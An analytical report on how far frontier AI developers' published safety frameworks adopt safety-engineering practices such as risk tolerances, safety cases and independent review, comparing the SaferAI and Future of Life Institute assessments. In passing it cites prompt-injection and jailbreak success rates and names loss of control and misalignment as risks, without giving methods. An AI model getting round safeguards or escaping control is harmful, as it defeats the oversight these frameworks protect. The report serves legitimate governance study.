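# Have safety engineering methods changed what frontier AI developers do?

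## What did AI developers borrow from safety engineering, and what would count as adopting it?

Safety engineering is the discipline of identifying how a technical system could cause harm, and of designing, operating and documenting the system so that the risk stays acceptable. It developed in industries where a single failure can kill many people, such as aviation, nuclear power and the railways. Since 2023, the companies that train the most capable AI models, usually called frontier developers, have published policies on severe risks that use much of its vocabulary, including risk thresholds, defence in depth, safety cases and independent review. In the older industries, each of these terms refers to a practice with people, records and deadlines attached, but a company can use the term without adopting the practice.

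### The borrowed terms

A level crossing, where a road runs across a railway, is enough to illustrate all of them.

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions. At the crossing, one hazard is a raised barrier while a train approaches. The hazard exists even if there is no car within a mile, and engineers want to find it before a car arrives.

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. A crossing on a farm track and a crossing beside a school can have the same hazards but very different risks.

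Risk tolerance is the most risk an organisation will accept, stated as the probability and severity of harm. A railway might accept no more than one fatal collision at its crossings over a set number of years. It would then have to rebuild or close crossings until its estimated rate of fatal collisions was within that limit.

A hazard register, or hazard log, is a maintained list of known hazards, each with its causes, controls, owner and status. The entry for the raised barrier would list a failed train detector as a cause, a warning light as a control, and the engineer who has to keep the entry current as the owner.

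Defence in depth means using several protective layers so that the failure of one does not lead to harm. A railway crossing, for example, has lights, a bell and a barrier. But if one detector triggers all three, a fault in that detector disables every layer at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

A safety case is an organised argument that uses evidence to show why a system is safe enough for one particular use in one particular setting. For example, the safety case for a railway crossing applies to a certain line speed and a certain volume of road traffic. If the railway doubles the speed of its trains, somebody has to make the argument again.

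Independent assurance means that the people who check safety claims do not answer to the people who made them. An inspector from a regulator qualifies, but the design engineer's deputy, however competent, does not.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence on advanced AI with contributions from over 100 experts, defines several of these terms for AI in much the same way. It finds that multiple developers' policies refer to defence in depth and some refer to safety cases, but that companies often set their risk tolerance only implicitly, through what they do. For the risk register, which is closely related to the hazard register, the report cites cybersecurity and other industries but gives no example from a frontier developer.

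### What a safety framework is

Safety frameworks are published policies for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks from a developer's own models. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the research organisation METR compared twelve such policies and found a shared pattern. The developer picks a few ways a model might contribute to very serious harm, most often by helping with biological weapons, helping with cyberattacks, or automating AI research. For each, it usually sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. It then tests its models against the thresholds and protects their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Nine of the twelve policies contain conditions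 for halting a release, and eight contain conditions for halting development.

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, for example, a model crosses one threshold when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and to deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic must then meet stricter standards for security and for protection against misuse.

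A threshold of this kind measures what a model can do, but the risk also depends on how many people would try to misuse the model, how often they would get past the safeguards and how much damage would follow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps a risk manager would expect between measuring a capability and judging the risk. The developer first states its risk tolerance. It then chooses a key risk indicator, which is a measurable proxy for the size of the risk, and a key control indicator, which is a measurable proxy for how well a safeguard works. It links the two in a rule, which might say that if the model's score on a test of weapons planning (the risk indicator) passes a given level, a filter must stop at least a given share of hostile requests (the control indicator). Finally, the developer has to use a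 model of how the harm would unfold to explain why that share, and not a lower one, keeps the remaining risk under the tolerance.

Developers adopted the if-then rule more readily than the reasoning that ties it to an amount of risk. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards, which codify practice from fields such as medical devices and aviation. The companies often did not state in their frameworks what they meant by risk, why they set thresholds where they did, or how a test result translates into likelihood and severity.

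Ziosi and colleagues also credit the frameworks with features that general standards lack or rarely include, such as channels for reporting serious incidents and third-party testing. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, responds to the charge of incomplete borrowing by arguing that conventional risk management may not be adequate for some of the risks in question, and that frameworks emerged for that reason. Stelling and colleagues partly agree, because older industries improved by learning from accidents, and an AI developer cannot count on doing so if the first accident might be irreversible or global. But they conclude that AI therefore calls for more work in advance than the older industries needed. The Forum's argument thus justifies replacing a borrowed practice with something better suited to AI, but does little to justify keeping a practice's name while dropping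 its content.

### How the vocabulary arrived

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. The company modelled its graded "AI Safety Levels" on biosafety levels, the containment grades for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, so the earliest conspicuous borrowing came from biology rather than aviation or nuclear power.

A month later, ahead of the first international AI Safety Summit, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which used more of the engineers' language. It described practices that developers already followed or researchers had proposed, including risk thresholds fixed in advance, a fresh assessment of the residual risk (what remains after safeguards), record-keeping, independent audits and the reporting of near misses. It also suggested criteria for accepting a risk, such as the test in British safety law that the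 risk be "as low as reasonably practicable". The government presented all of this as optional.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. It would continue developing or deploying a model only if it judged that the residual risk would stay below the threshold. If no mitigation could achieve that, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

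The signatories also promised to be open about how they carried this out, and to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing the risks and the company's adherence. That wording allows a company to answer that outsiders take no part. The text does not mention hazard registers, safety cases or defence in depth. At Seoul, the companies accepted the idea of a limit on risk and a duty to stop at it, but each company chooses its own limit and judges for itself whether it has reached it.

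The plainest acknowledgement of borrowing from safety engineering came in October 2024. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic wrote that it was drawing on risk management practices from "other high-consequence industries", and that safety case methods had inspired how it would judge whether its safeguards were adequate. On the same day it described its planned protections against misuse as defence in depth, a description that remains in its public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). The plan, which Anthropic labelled non-binding, has four layers: controls on who gets access, filters that screen requests and answers as they happen, slower and closer monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for detecting and patching new ways around the other layers.

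*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, noted that the first version of the policy had listed particular safeguards, while the new one came closer to a promise to make a safety case later. The commentary accepted the reason for the change, which was that the right safeguards are hard to name years ahead. But it argued that such a promise is only as good as the procedure for judging the eventual safety case, and that this procedure amounted to little more than a decision by the chief executive and the company's own Responsible Scaling Officer. It said a more ambitious policy would have brought in strong outside auditors.

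By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Four more organisations had joined the original sixteen signatories by then. Stelling and colleagues list six signatories that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung Electronics, which signed at Seoul, are on neither list. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed nor published a framework.

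The wording and some of the commitments have continued to change since then. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July 2026, has sections on risk reports and on outside review of those reports. Risk reports are published accounts of the risks a developer's models pose and the safeguards against them.

### Five levels of adoption

In ordinary speech, a developer "uses" defence in depth whether it has written a sentence about it or built a working set of independent barriers. Five questions distinguish the two: whether the developer names the practice, whether it promises something specific, whether it has carried out the promise and kept a record, whether someone independent has checked, and whether the practice can change a decision.

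Suppose the owners of a paint factory claim to keep a hazard register. At the lowest level of adoption, they only mention the register in the factory's brochure. At the second level, they promise that the safety manager will log every solvent leak and ventilation fault within a day, assign each one to a named person, and close no entry without a test. An outsider could then show that the factory had broken this promise, which wouldn't be possible with only the brochure.

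At the third level the register exists and people use it. Entry 14, dated 3 March, concerns solvent vapour near the drying oven. The cause is a worn fan, the control is a vapour alarm, the owner is the head of maintenance and the status is open. At the fourth level an inspector who does not answer to the factory's managers reads entry 14 and checks the fan. She also looks for hazards that have no entry, since a register can look tidy because it leaves hazards out. At the fifth level, when the managers want to start a night shift in April, they postpone it because entry 14 is still open.

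A factory can reach the levels out of order. Managers might delay a shift because of a register that no outsider has seen, and an inspector might approve a register that the managers ignore. The fifth level is the hardest to observe, because a register that never stops anyone from doing what they planned leaves no trace of its influence. A written rule that an open entry blocks a new shift is some evidence, but a delay that cost the factory money is better evidence if a record connects the delay to the entry.

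For AI developers, the difference between the first two levels depends on wording. Stelling and colleagues gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will", because a developer can't break a promise that it only "may consider" something. The UK government had proposed a stricter test in 2023, under which a company should define its thresholds through observations specific enough that several people with the same information would agree on whether a model had met the thresholds.

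Anthropic's first year under its own policy is a small example of a practice that reached the third level but not the fourth. The company had promised to evaluate its models every three months. In October 2024 it reviewed its own compliance and reported that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late, and that some tests had lacked standard techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The promise was specific enough to break, and there was a record of the breach. But Anthropic itself looked for the lapses and judged that they posed minimal risk, and its new policy lengthened the interval to six months.

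### Why public evidence misleads in both directions

Outsiders learn about these practices almost entirely from what the developers publish, and a company may do more than it publishes. Stelling and colleagues, who scored only the frameworks, give the example of open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a model without a fixed list of dangers. Anthropic described such work in 2022, but if its current framework does not mention it, a reviewer cannot tell whether the company still does it or tried it once and stopped.

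The agreement companies signed, announced by the UK and Republic of Korea governments, lets them withhold some information. They promised transparency except about details that would increase risk, or that would divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They were to share those details with trusted parties instead, including their home governments as appropriate. A government may therefore hold evidence that no published review has used.

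A company may also do less than it promises. xAI said in its framework that it would share its evaluation results, but then released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Anyone grading xAI on the framework alone would have given it credit for a practice it did not follow when it released Grok 4. A promise can also be inadequate even if the company keeps it. Stelling and colleagues point out that a developer can set its thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model in time, or hire auditors who lack the expertise or independence to find problems.

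The law has begun to hold AI developers to their promises. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, although it is still unclear what would count as a violation. Older industries also rely on regulators to review what the public cannot see. A nuclear operator, for example, keeps parts of its safety case private, but a regulator reads those parts and can refuse permission to run the plant. Without such a review, the public cannot judge how careful a company is from how much or how well it writes about safety.

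Stelling and colleagues treat a gap in a company's framework as a likely gap in its risk management, because they chose practices that they think developers ought to document publicly. This is a reasonable way to grade a document meant to provide accountability, but it is weaker evidence of what companies do, since a company may have done the work without publishing it. A published promise establishes the second level of adoption but no higher level.

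## What do outside reviews of the safety frameworks find?

The most detailed review of what developers have promised comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management. Its researchers, Stelling and colleagues, scored the twelve published frameworks against practices they consider standard in older high-risk industries. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 18% or less. Interpreting these scores requires knowing what a company would have to write to score 100% and how much the scorers relied on their own judgment.

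### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

The team derived 65 criteria from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) by Siméon Campos and colleagues, which combines established practice from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and banking with newer practice in AI. Three of the study's six authors also worked on that paper.

The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers how a company finds risks and works out how they could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company accepts and which measurable thresholds follow from that. Risk treatment covers the safeguards and the checks that they keep working. Risk governance covers who decides, who can object and who audits. Within each group, the team gave more weight to the criteria it thought mattered most.

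For each criterion, a framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, and vague wording lowered its score. A score of 0% means that the company does not mention the practice, 25% that it addresses the practice partially and with little information, and 50% that it describes a structured approach with important gaps.

One criterion is how often a company tests its models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic scored 100% because it set the interval between tests in terms of both time and computing power used. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90% for promising a test every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less, mostly because they did not commit to a regular schedule.

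One researcher proposed the scores for the first three groups of criteria and another proposed those for governance. Two more then checked every score for sound reasoning and for consistency between companies, and the team continued until few disagreements remained. They published a score for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, along with their reasons, the passages they relied on and a suggestion for improvement, so outsiders can dispute individual scores. But because one person proposed each score before the others reviewed it, the procedure does not measure how much two people scoring separately would have differed.

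| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
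| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

No company reached 50% in any of the four groups, although some did well on single criteria. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for setting out how they decide whether to develop or release a model. On protecting model weights from theft, Amazon scored 74% for nearly three pages of measures naming particular encryption standards, while xAI and Naver scored 0%. The best score for safeguards against misuse was only 40%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the gap exists because security teams can draw on established cybersecurity methods, while people who design AI safeguards have no equivalent.

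Companies scored lowest on dealing with dangers they do not yet understand. The median score for measures against loss of control, meaning a model acting outside human control, was 6%. Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks, stating how much risk they would accept, and internal audit.

### The peer ceiling

The last row of the table shows what SaferAI calls the peer ceiling. Suppose a reviewer scores two companies on who can stop a release and how often the company tests its safeguards, with equal weight on each. Company A scores 90% and 10%, for an average of 50%. Company B scores 10% and 50%, for an average of 30%. The peer ceiling is the average of the higher score on each criterion, 90% and 50%, which is 70%. A framework could score 70% by combining what Company A has already written on the first criterion with what Company B has already written on the second.

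A framework that matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues conclude from this peer ceiling that companies could write much stronger frameworks now by copying each other's best provisions. This is a good answer to a company that calls a promise impractical when a competitor has already made it, but it is weaker evidence that one company could keep all of the promises at once. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that the team counts as being at the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). A company with less capable models may find it easier to make an ambitious promise, since it is less likely to have to act on it soon.

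The ceiling also uses the best of twelve scores on each criterion, and sometimes the reviewers will have set that score too high. Scoring errors tend to cancel out in an average, but using only the best scores pushes the result up.

The gap between the ceiling and the median is widest for governance, at 55 percentage points, and narrowest for risk analysis and evaluation, at 22. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the causes differ. Banking, nuclear power and aviation have long had risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors, so an AI developer without them has mostly failed to adopt existing practices. For risk analysis and evaluation, there may not yet be a mature method for developers to adopt that measures the risk from an AI model and sets a limit on it.

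If this is right, the novelty of AI is a weak excuse for the low governance scores. But part of the gap may come from what companies choose to publish. Microsoft and Amazon have established corporate governance, yet they scored only 25% and 21%, and they may have internal checks that they did not describe in their frameworks. It is also easy to name a committee in a document, which may be one reason the governance ceiling is so high.

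### The Future of Life Institute's panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, relies on a panel of experts instead of a checklist. The institute, a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, news reports and test results. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains: safety frameworks, risk assessment, current harms, governance, information sharing, and "existential safety", which covers plans for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The institute also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered.

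Seven specialists in AI and its governance then graded the companies, although not every panellist graded every domain. Each panellist gave a company one letter per domain and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the letters to numbers, with 4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B and so on, and averaged them.

| Company | SaferAI, overall | Future of Life Institute, safety framework | Future of Life Institute, overall |
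|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |
| Z.ai | no framework | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | no framework | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | no framework | F | F |
| Mistral | no framework | F | F |

The grades for Chinese companies show how much a panel can differ from a checklist. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have published no framework, so SaferAI had nothing to score. The Future of Life Institute gave its panellists a summary of Chinese regulation and says these companies' ratings largely reflect that regulation. Yet Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D- on safety frameworks, while DeepSeek received an F. The panellists may have had good reasons for the difference, but the institute keeps their individual grades confidential and set no fixed weights, so readers cannot tell which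 evidence led to it.

On the other hand, a panellist can treat one flaw as decisive, which is not easily done with a checklist. SaferAI gave OpenAI 90% for having a Safety Advisory Group, which assesses risks and advises the company's leaders. It gave OpenAI 50% on a separate criterion, whether anyone can challenge management, partly because the leaders can decide without the group. The institute's first recommendation to OpenAI was to fix this weakness by removing the leaders' power to override the group.

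The two reviews found many of the same faults. The institute wrote that the frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. It also criticised several leading companies for weakening their promises to pause.

Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the index does not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases open models, which anyone can download and modify. A company that does this can still identify risks before release and say who makes the decisions, although some safeguards are harder because it cannot monitor or withdraw a model that runs on other people's computers. Meta has also released open models and published a framework, and Mistral agreed to publish one when it signed the Seoul commitments.

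### How independent the reviews are of each other

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, finds that companies often set their risk tolerance only implicitly. The report does not rank companies, but this finding is consistent with the low scores that SaferAI gave on that point. Governments commissioned the series at the first AI Safety Summit, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, but the experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content.

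However, the three reviews share people and evidence. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI is an author of both the SaferAI study and the international report. The Future of Life Institute took its four indicators for safety frameworks, and the evidence behind them, from SaferAI, although its own panel did the grading. Agreement between the three is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviews would be. Disagreement is more informative, because it shows where the same material allows different judgements.

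### Why the rankings disagree

SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, but Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute also ranks Google DeepMind higher.

Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each review measures. Meta's framework describes specific ways its models could contribute to a catastrophe, such as automating an entire attack on a well-defended corporate network, and commits in detail to monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind's framework more often leaves the company a choice, for example by saying safeguards "may be updated if deemed necessary". A review of the frameworks alone will therefore favour Meta. The other reviews also consider things like published safety research and model cards, which can outweigh a vague framework.

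This cannot be the whole explanation, because the institute's panel also graded Google DeepMind above Meta in the domain that covers only frameworks. The panel had later evidence, though, and the difference was small, with a C for Google DeepMind and a C- for Meta. The gap has narrowed since December 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+ for their frameworks.

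A one-point lead in SaferAI's scores is also too small to mean much. If all 65 criteria counted equally, raising three of Google DeepMind's scores from 25% to 50% would close the gap. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between those two scores is not always sharp and that reasonable people might disagree about it. Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI could disappear just as easily. The 26-point gap between Anthropic and Cohere means more, because a scorer would have to raise Cohere by about one such step on every criterion to close it.

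### What the scores can support

Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as an aspirational benchmark and do not claim that companies could meet all of them today. The scores measure how far each framework is from an ideal one, so Anthropic's 34% does not mean that it manages risk a third as well as an airline does. The researchers did not score an airline or a nuclear operator in the same way, and a nuclear operator might also fall well short of 100% if reviewers could read only what it publishes.

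The wording of SaferAI's scale can also mislead. The team defined 50% partly as "evidence of partial implementation" and 75% as implementation that "appears thorough". But the scorers read only the frameworks, so even a high score is evidence only of a detailed promise, the second level of adoption.

The Future of Life Institute comes somewhat closer to assessing what companies do. Its risk assessment grades consider which tests companies have run on their current models, regardless of what their frameworks promise. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, and no other company scored above a D+. These grades still depend on what the companies disclose, and the institute says that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are true. Some of its other indicators reflect its own priorities. For example, its information sharing grades consider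 whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. Neither affects the grades for safety frameworks, but both can affect the overall ranking.

SaferAI also helped to write one of the frameworks it scored, that of G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates that came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in their footnotes. The conflict of interest makes little difference to the main result, since the median is still 18% without G42, but it matters more for the peer ceiling. G42 scored 90% for having a management committee dedicated to risk, and the next-best company scored 25%, so the ceiling on that criterion depends on a framework that SaferAI helped to write. Even with SaferAI's help, G42 scored only 24% overall. Either the benchmark is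 very demanding, or G42 left out much of what SaferAI would have recommended.

### Scores for policies that have since changed

SaferAI changed its method, so its older scores are hard to compare with its newer ones. In July 2025, it gave Anthropic 35% and Meta 22%, and Meta had scored 14% a year earlier, according to MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025). The July ratings already used 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), and they are within a point of the later study's figures. But in 2024 SaferAI assessed all of a company's public documents, including research papers, and in 2025 it assessed the frameworks. Some of Meta's apparent improvement may therefore come from the change of method.

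Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. The company replaced that version in February 2026, after SaferAI finished its assessment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, adds sections on risk reports and on how to choose outside reviewers and what access to give them. It also drops the company's promise to pause on its own if its safeguards are not ready. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's main justification is that the level of risk depends on what all frontier developers do.

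Under SaferAI's criteria, these changes could raise Anthropic's score for outside review but lower its score for committing to stop development if safeguards fall short. Version 2.2 shared the highest score for that commitment, 50%. SaferAI updated its public ranking in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, but the figures in SaferAI's study are still for version 2.2.

The institute's panel graded Anthropic again after the change and raised its grade for the framework from C+ to B-, even though the institute called on Anthropic to reverse its retreat on pausing. The institute praised the framework's level of detail and its commitments to outside audits, which may explain the rise, but the panel also had a new member. The panel considered evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so the B- does not take account of version 3.4 of the policy, which came into force in July.

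## Has any developer said how much risk it will accept?

By December 2025, several frontier developers had described the harms they most wanted to prevent, and some had quantified them in deaths or dollars. None had published the highest probability of such harms they would accept, and Anthropic's July 2026 policy doesn't give one either. In aviation and industrial safety, a risk tolerance includes both the harm and its maximum acceptable probability, because engineers use it to work out how reliable a safeguard must be.

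### Limits in aviation and industry

American and European regulators limit the probability of each catastrophic aircraft failure, meaning one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many of the people on board, to about one in a billion per flight hour. They based this limit on older airliners, which had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours. About a tenth of those accidents came from faults in the aircraft's systems, which makes one per ten million hours. The regulators did not want new designs to do worse, so they used that rate as the limit for all catastrophic failures combined. They assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each a hundredth of the total.

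The hundred was a round guess, but designers can still use the resulting limit. If a flight computer fails once in 100,000 hours, a design that depends on one computer exceeds the limit by a factor of 10,000. Two computers would both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, which is within the limit, provided no single cause can disable both.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates risks from work, set out limits on individual risk in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It treats a yearly chance of death above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for most workers, and above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. It usually asks for nothing more when the chance is below 1 in a million. Between these levels, an operator has to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.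 The regulator also proposed that an industrial site should have no more than a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 or more people.

### From a tolerance to a safeguard target

The following example shows how a developer could use a limit of that kind. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose that people make 20 serious attempts a year to use a certain model in a mass-casualty attack, and that each attempt has a 1% chance of success if the model has no safeguards. That gives 0.2 successful attacks a year, or one every five years. The developer will accept a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000. If *p* is the share of attempts that get past the safeguards, then

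20 × 0.01 × *p* ≤ 0.0001

and *p* can be at most 0.0005. The safeguards may let through no more than 1 attempt in 2,000.

The key risk indicator here would be a test score that corresponds to the 1% chance of success. The key control indicator would be the share of attempts that get through the safeguards. If a new model raised the chance of success to 5%, the safeguards could let through only 1 attempt in 10,000. If the model stayed the same but the number of attempts rose to 200 a year, the target would be 1 in 20,000. A developer therefore has to monitor the attackers as well as the model. Stelling and colleagues found that ten of the twelve companies made little or no commitment to do this. Google DeepMind did best, by including information other than test results in its assessments. Meta acknowledged that lack of money may become less of a barrier to misuse.

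The example also assumes that an attacker gives up after one refusal. If each attacker can try ten times, with an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of getting through each time, the yearly risk is about ten times the tolerance. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) includes developers' own results for prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards. With ten tries, attackers succeeded about half the time. Prompt injection differs from the misuse in the example, so this result cannot simply replace *p*, but it is evidence that safeguards can be measured.

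### The harms that developers describe

| Company | Harm described | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure | None stated |
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None stated |
| Meta | A list of "catastrophic outcomes", including widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud | None stated |
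| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", not defined | None stated |
| Anthropic | The most severe harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems | None stated |

The entry for Anthropic comes from version 3.4 of its policy. The other entries come from the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed in 2025.

xAI's line for deaths is at least ten times lower than OpenAI's, and its line for damage is at least a hundred times lower. This does not make xAI the more cautious company. It might accept a 1 in 100 chance of a hundred deaths each year while OpenAI refused a 1 in a million chance of several thousand, and neither company has published anything that would rule this out. Stelling and colleagues found that no company expressed its tolerance by combining severity with probability.

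Meta's list of outcomes that "we must strive to prevent" earned 75%, the highest score for a tolerance in words. Meta must accept some risk of these outcomes, since no safeguard works every time and it could not release a capable model if it accepted none. It does not say in the list how much risk it accepts. Meta received 10% on the criterion for numerical tolerances because it said it hoped that publishing its approach would encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits.

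Google DeepMind explicitly exempts misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, from its risk acceptance criteria. It explains that its thresholds for this danger are exploratory and only illustrate its thinking. xAI likewise states no risk tolerance for loss of control, although it does state one for misuse.

NVIDIA comes closer to the engineers' method, since it scores a risk by multiplying likelihood, severity and "observability". But Stelling and colleagues found no apparent connection between the scores and any account of how a harm would unfold. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of various harms from low to very high. Both companies can therefore rank risks to help decide what to work on first, but a ranking doesn't establish when a risk is too high.

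Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with legal definitions in separate documents. One such definition, in California's Senate Bill 53, covers a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. California's legislators, like the companies, gave numbers for the severity but described the probability only in words.

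### Thresholds and targets without a tolerance

A few companies put numbers in their capability thresholds. OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement includes a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's current threshold for automated AI research includes a doubling of the rate of progress, if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it. An outsider could more easily argue about whether a company has reached such a threshold than about whether a model provides "meaningful uplift", the kind of phrase that Stelling and colleagues found in most frameworks. But these numbers measure the speed of research, and neither company's framework shows how a fivefold or twofold speed-up translates into a probability of catastrophe.

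Numerical targets are even rarer for safeguards against misuse. Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than 10% for setting them, and their example of such a target was a maximum rate of successful jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). OpenAI came closest, with separate aims, stated without numbers, for resisting jailbreaks, detecting harmful use and restricting access to trusted users.

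xAI has set a numerical target, although it did not derive it from a risk tolerance. In its framework of August 2025, xAI wrote that it would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries in testing. In the invented example above, safeguards that let through 1 attempt in 20 would exceed the tolerance a hundredfold. Whether the target is adequate for xAI's own models depends on how many people attack them, how hard they try and what they could do with the answers.

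Companies have been more specific about protecting model weights. Google DeepMind uses security levels from RAND, an American research organisation, which grade protection by the kind of attacker it should stop. It also explains why a more capable model needs a higher level. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind 50%, the highest score of any company, for justifying its pairs of thresholds and safeguards. But no company showed in advance that applying its safeguards at the chosen thresholds would keep the remaining risk below a stated tolerance.

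Anthropic's newer policy instead requires the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons to be at least as robust as the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers, the screening system it introduced in 2025. A tester could check this by running the same attacks against both versions. This would show whether the filters had got worse, but not whether the original ones were good enough. To address that, the policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it, and the policy gives no number for "significantly".

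Companies still based their decisions on qualitative criteria in 2026. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework. Two weeks later, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company applied the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity to a model for the first time. OpenAI describes a model at this threshold as one that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, the test for moving a model to the next stage is whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for its capabilities and access.

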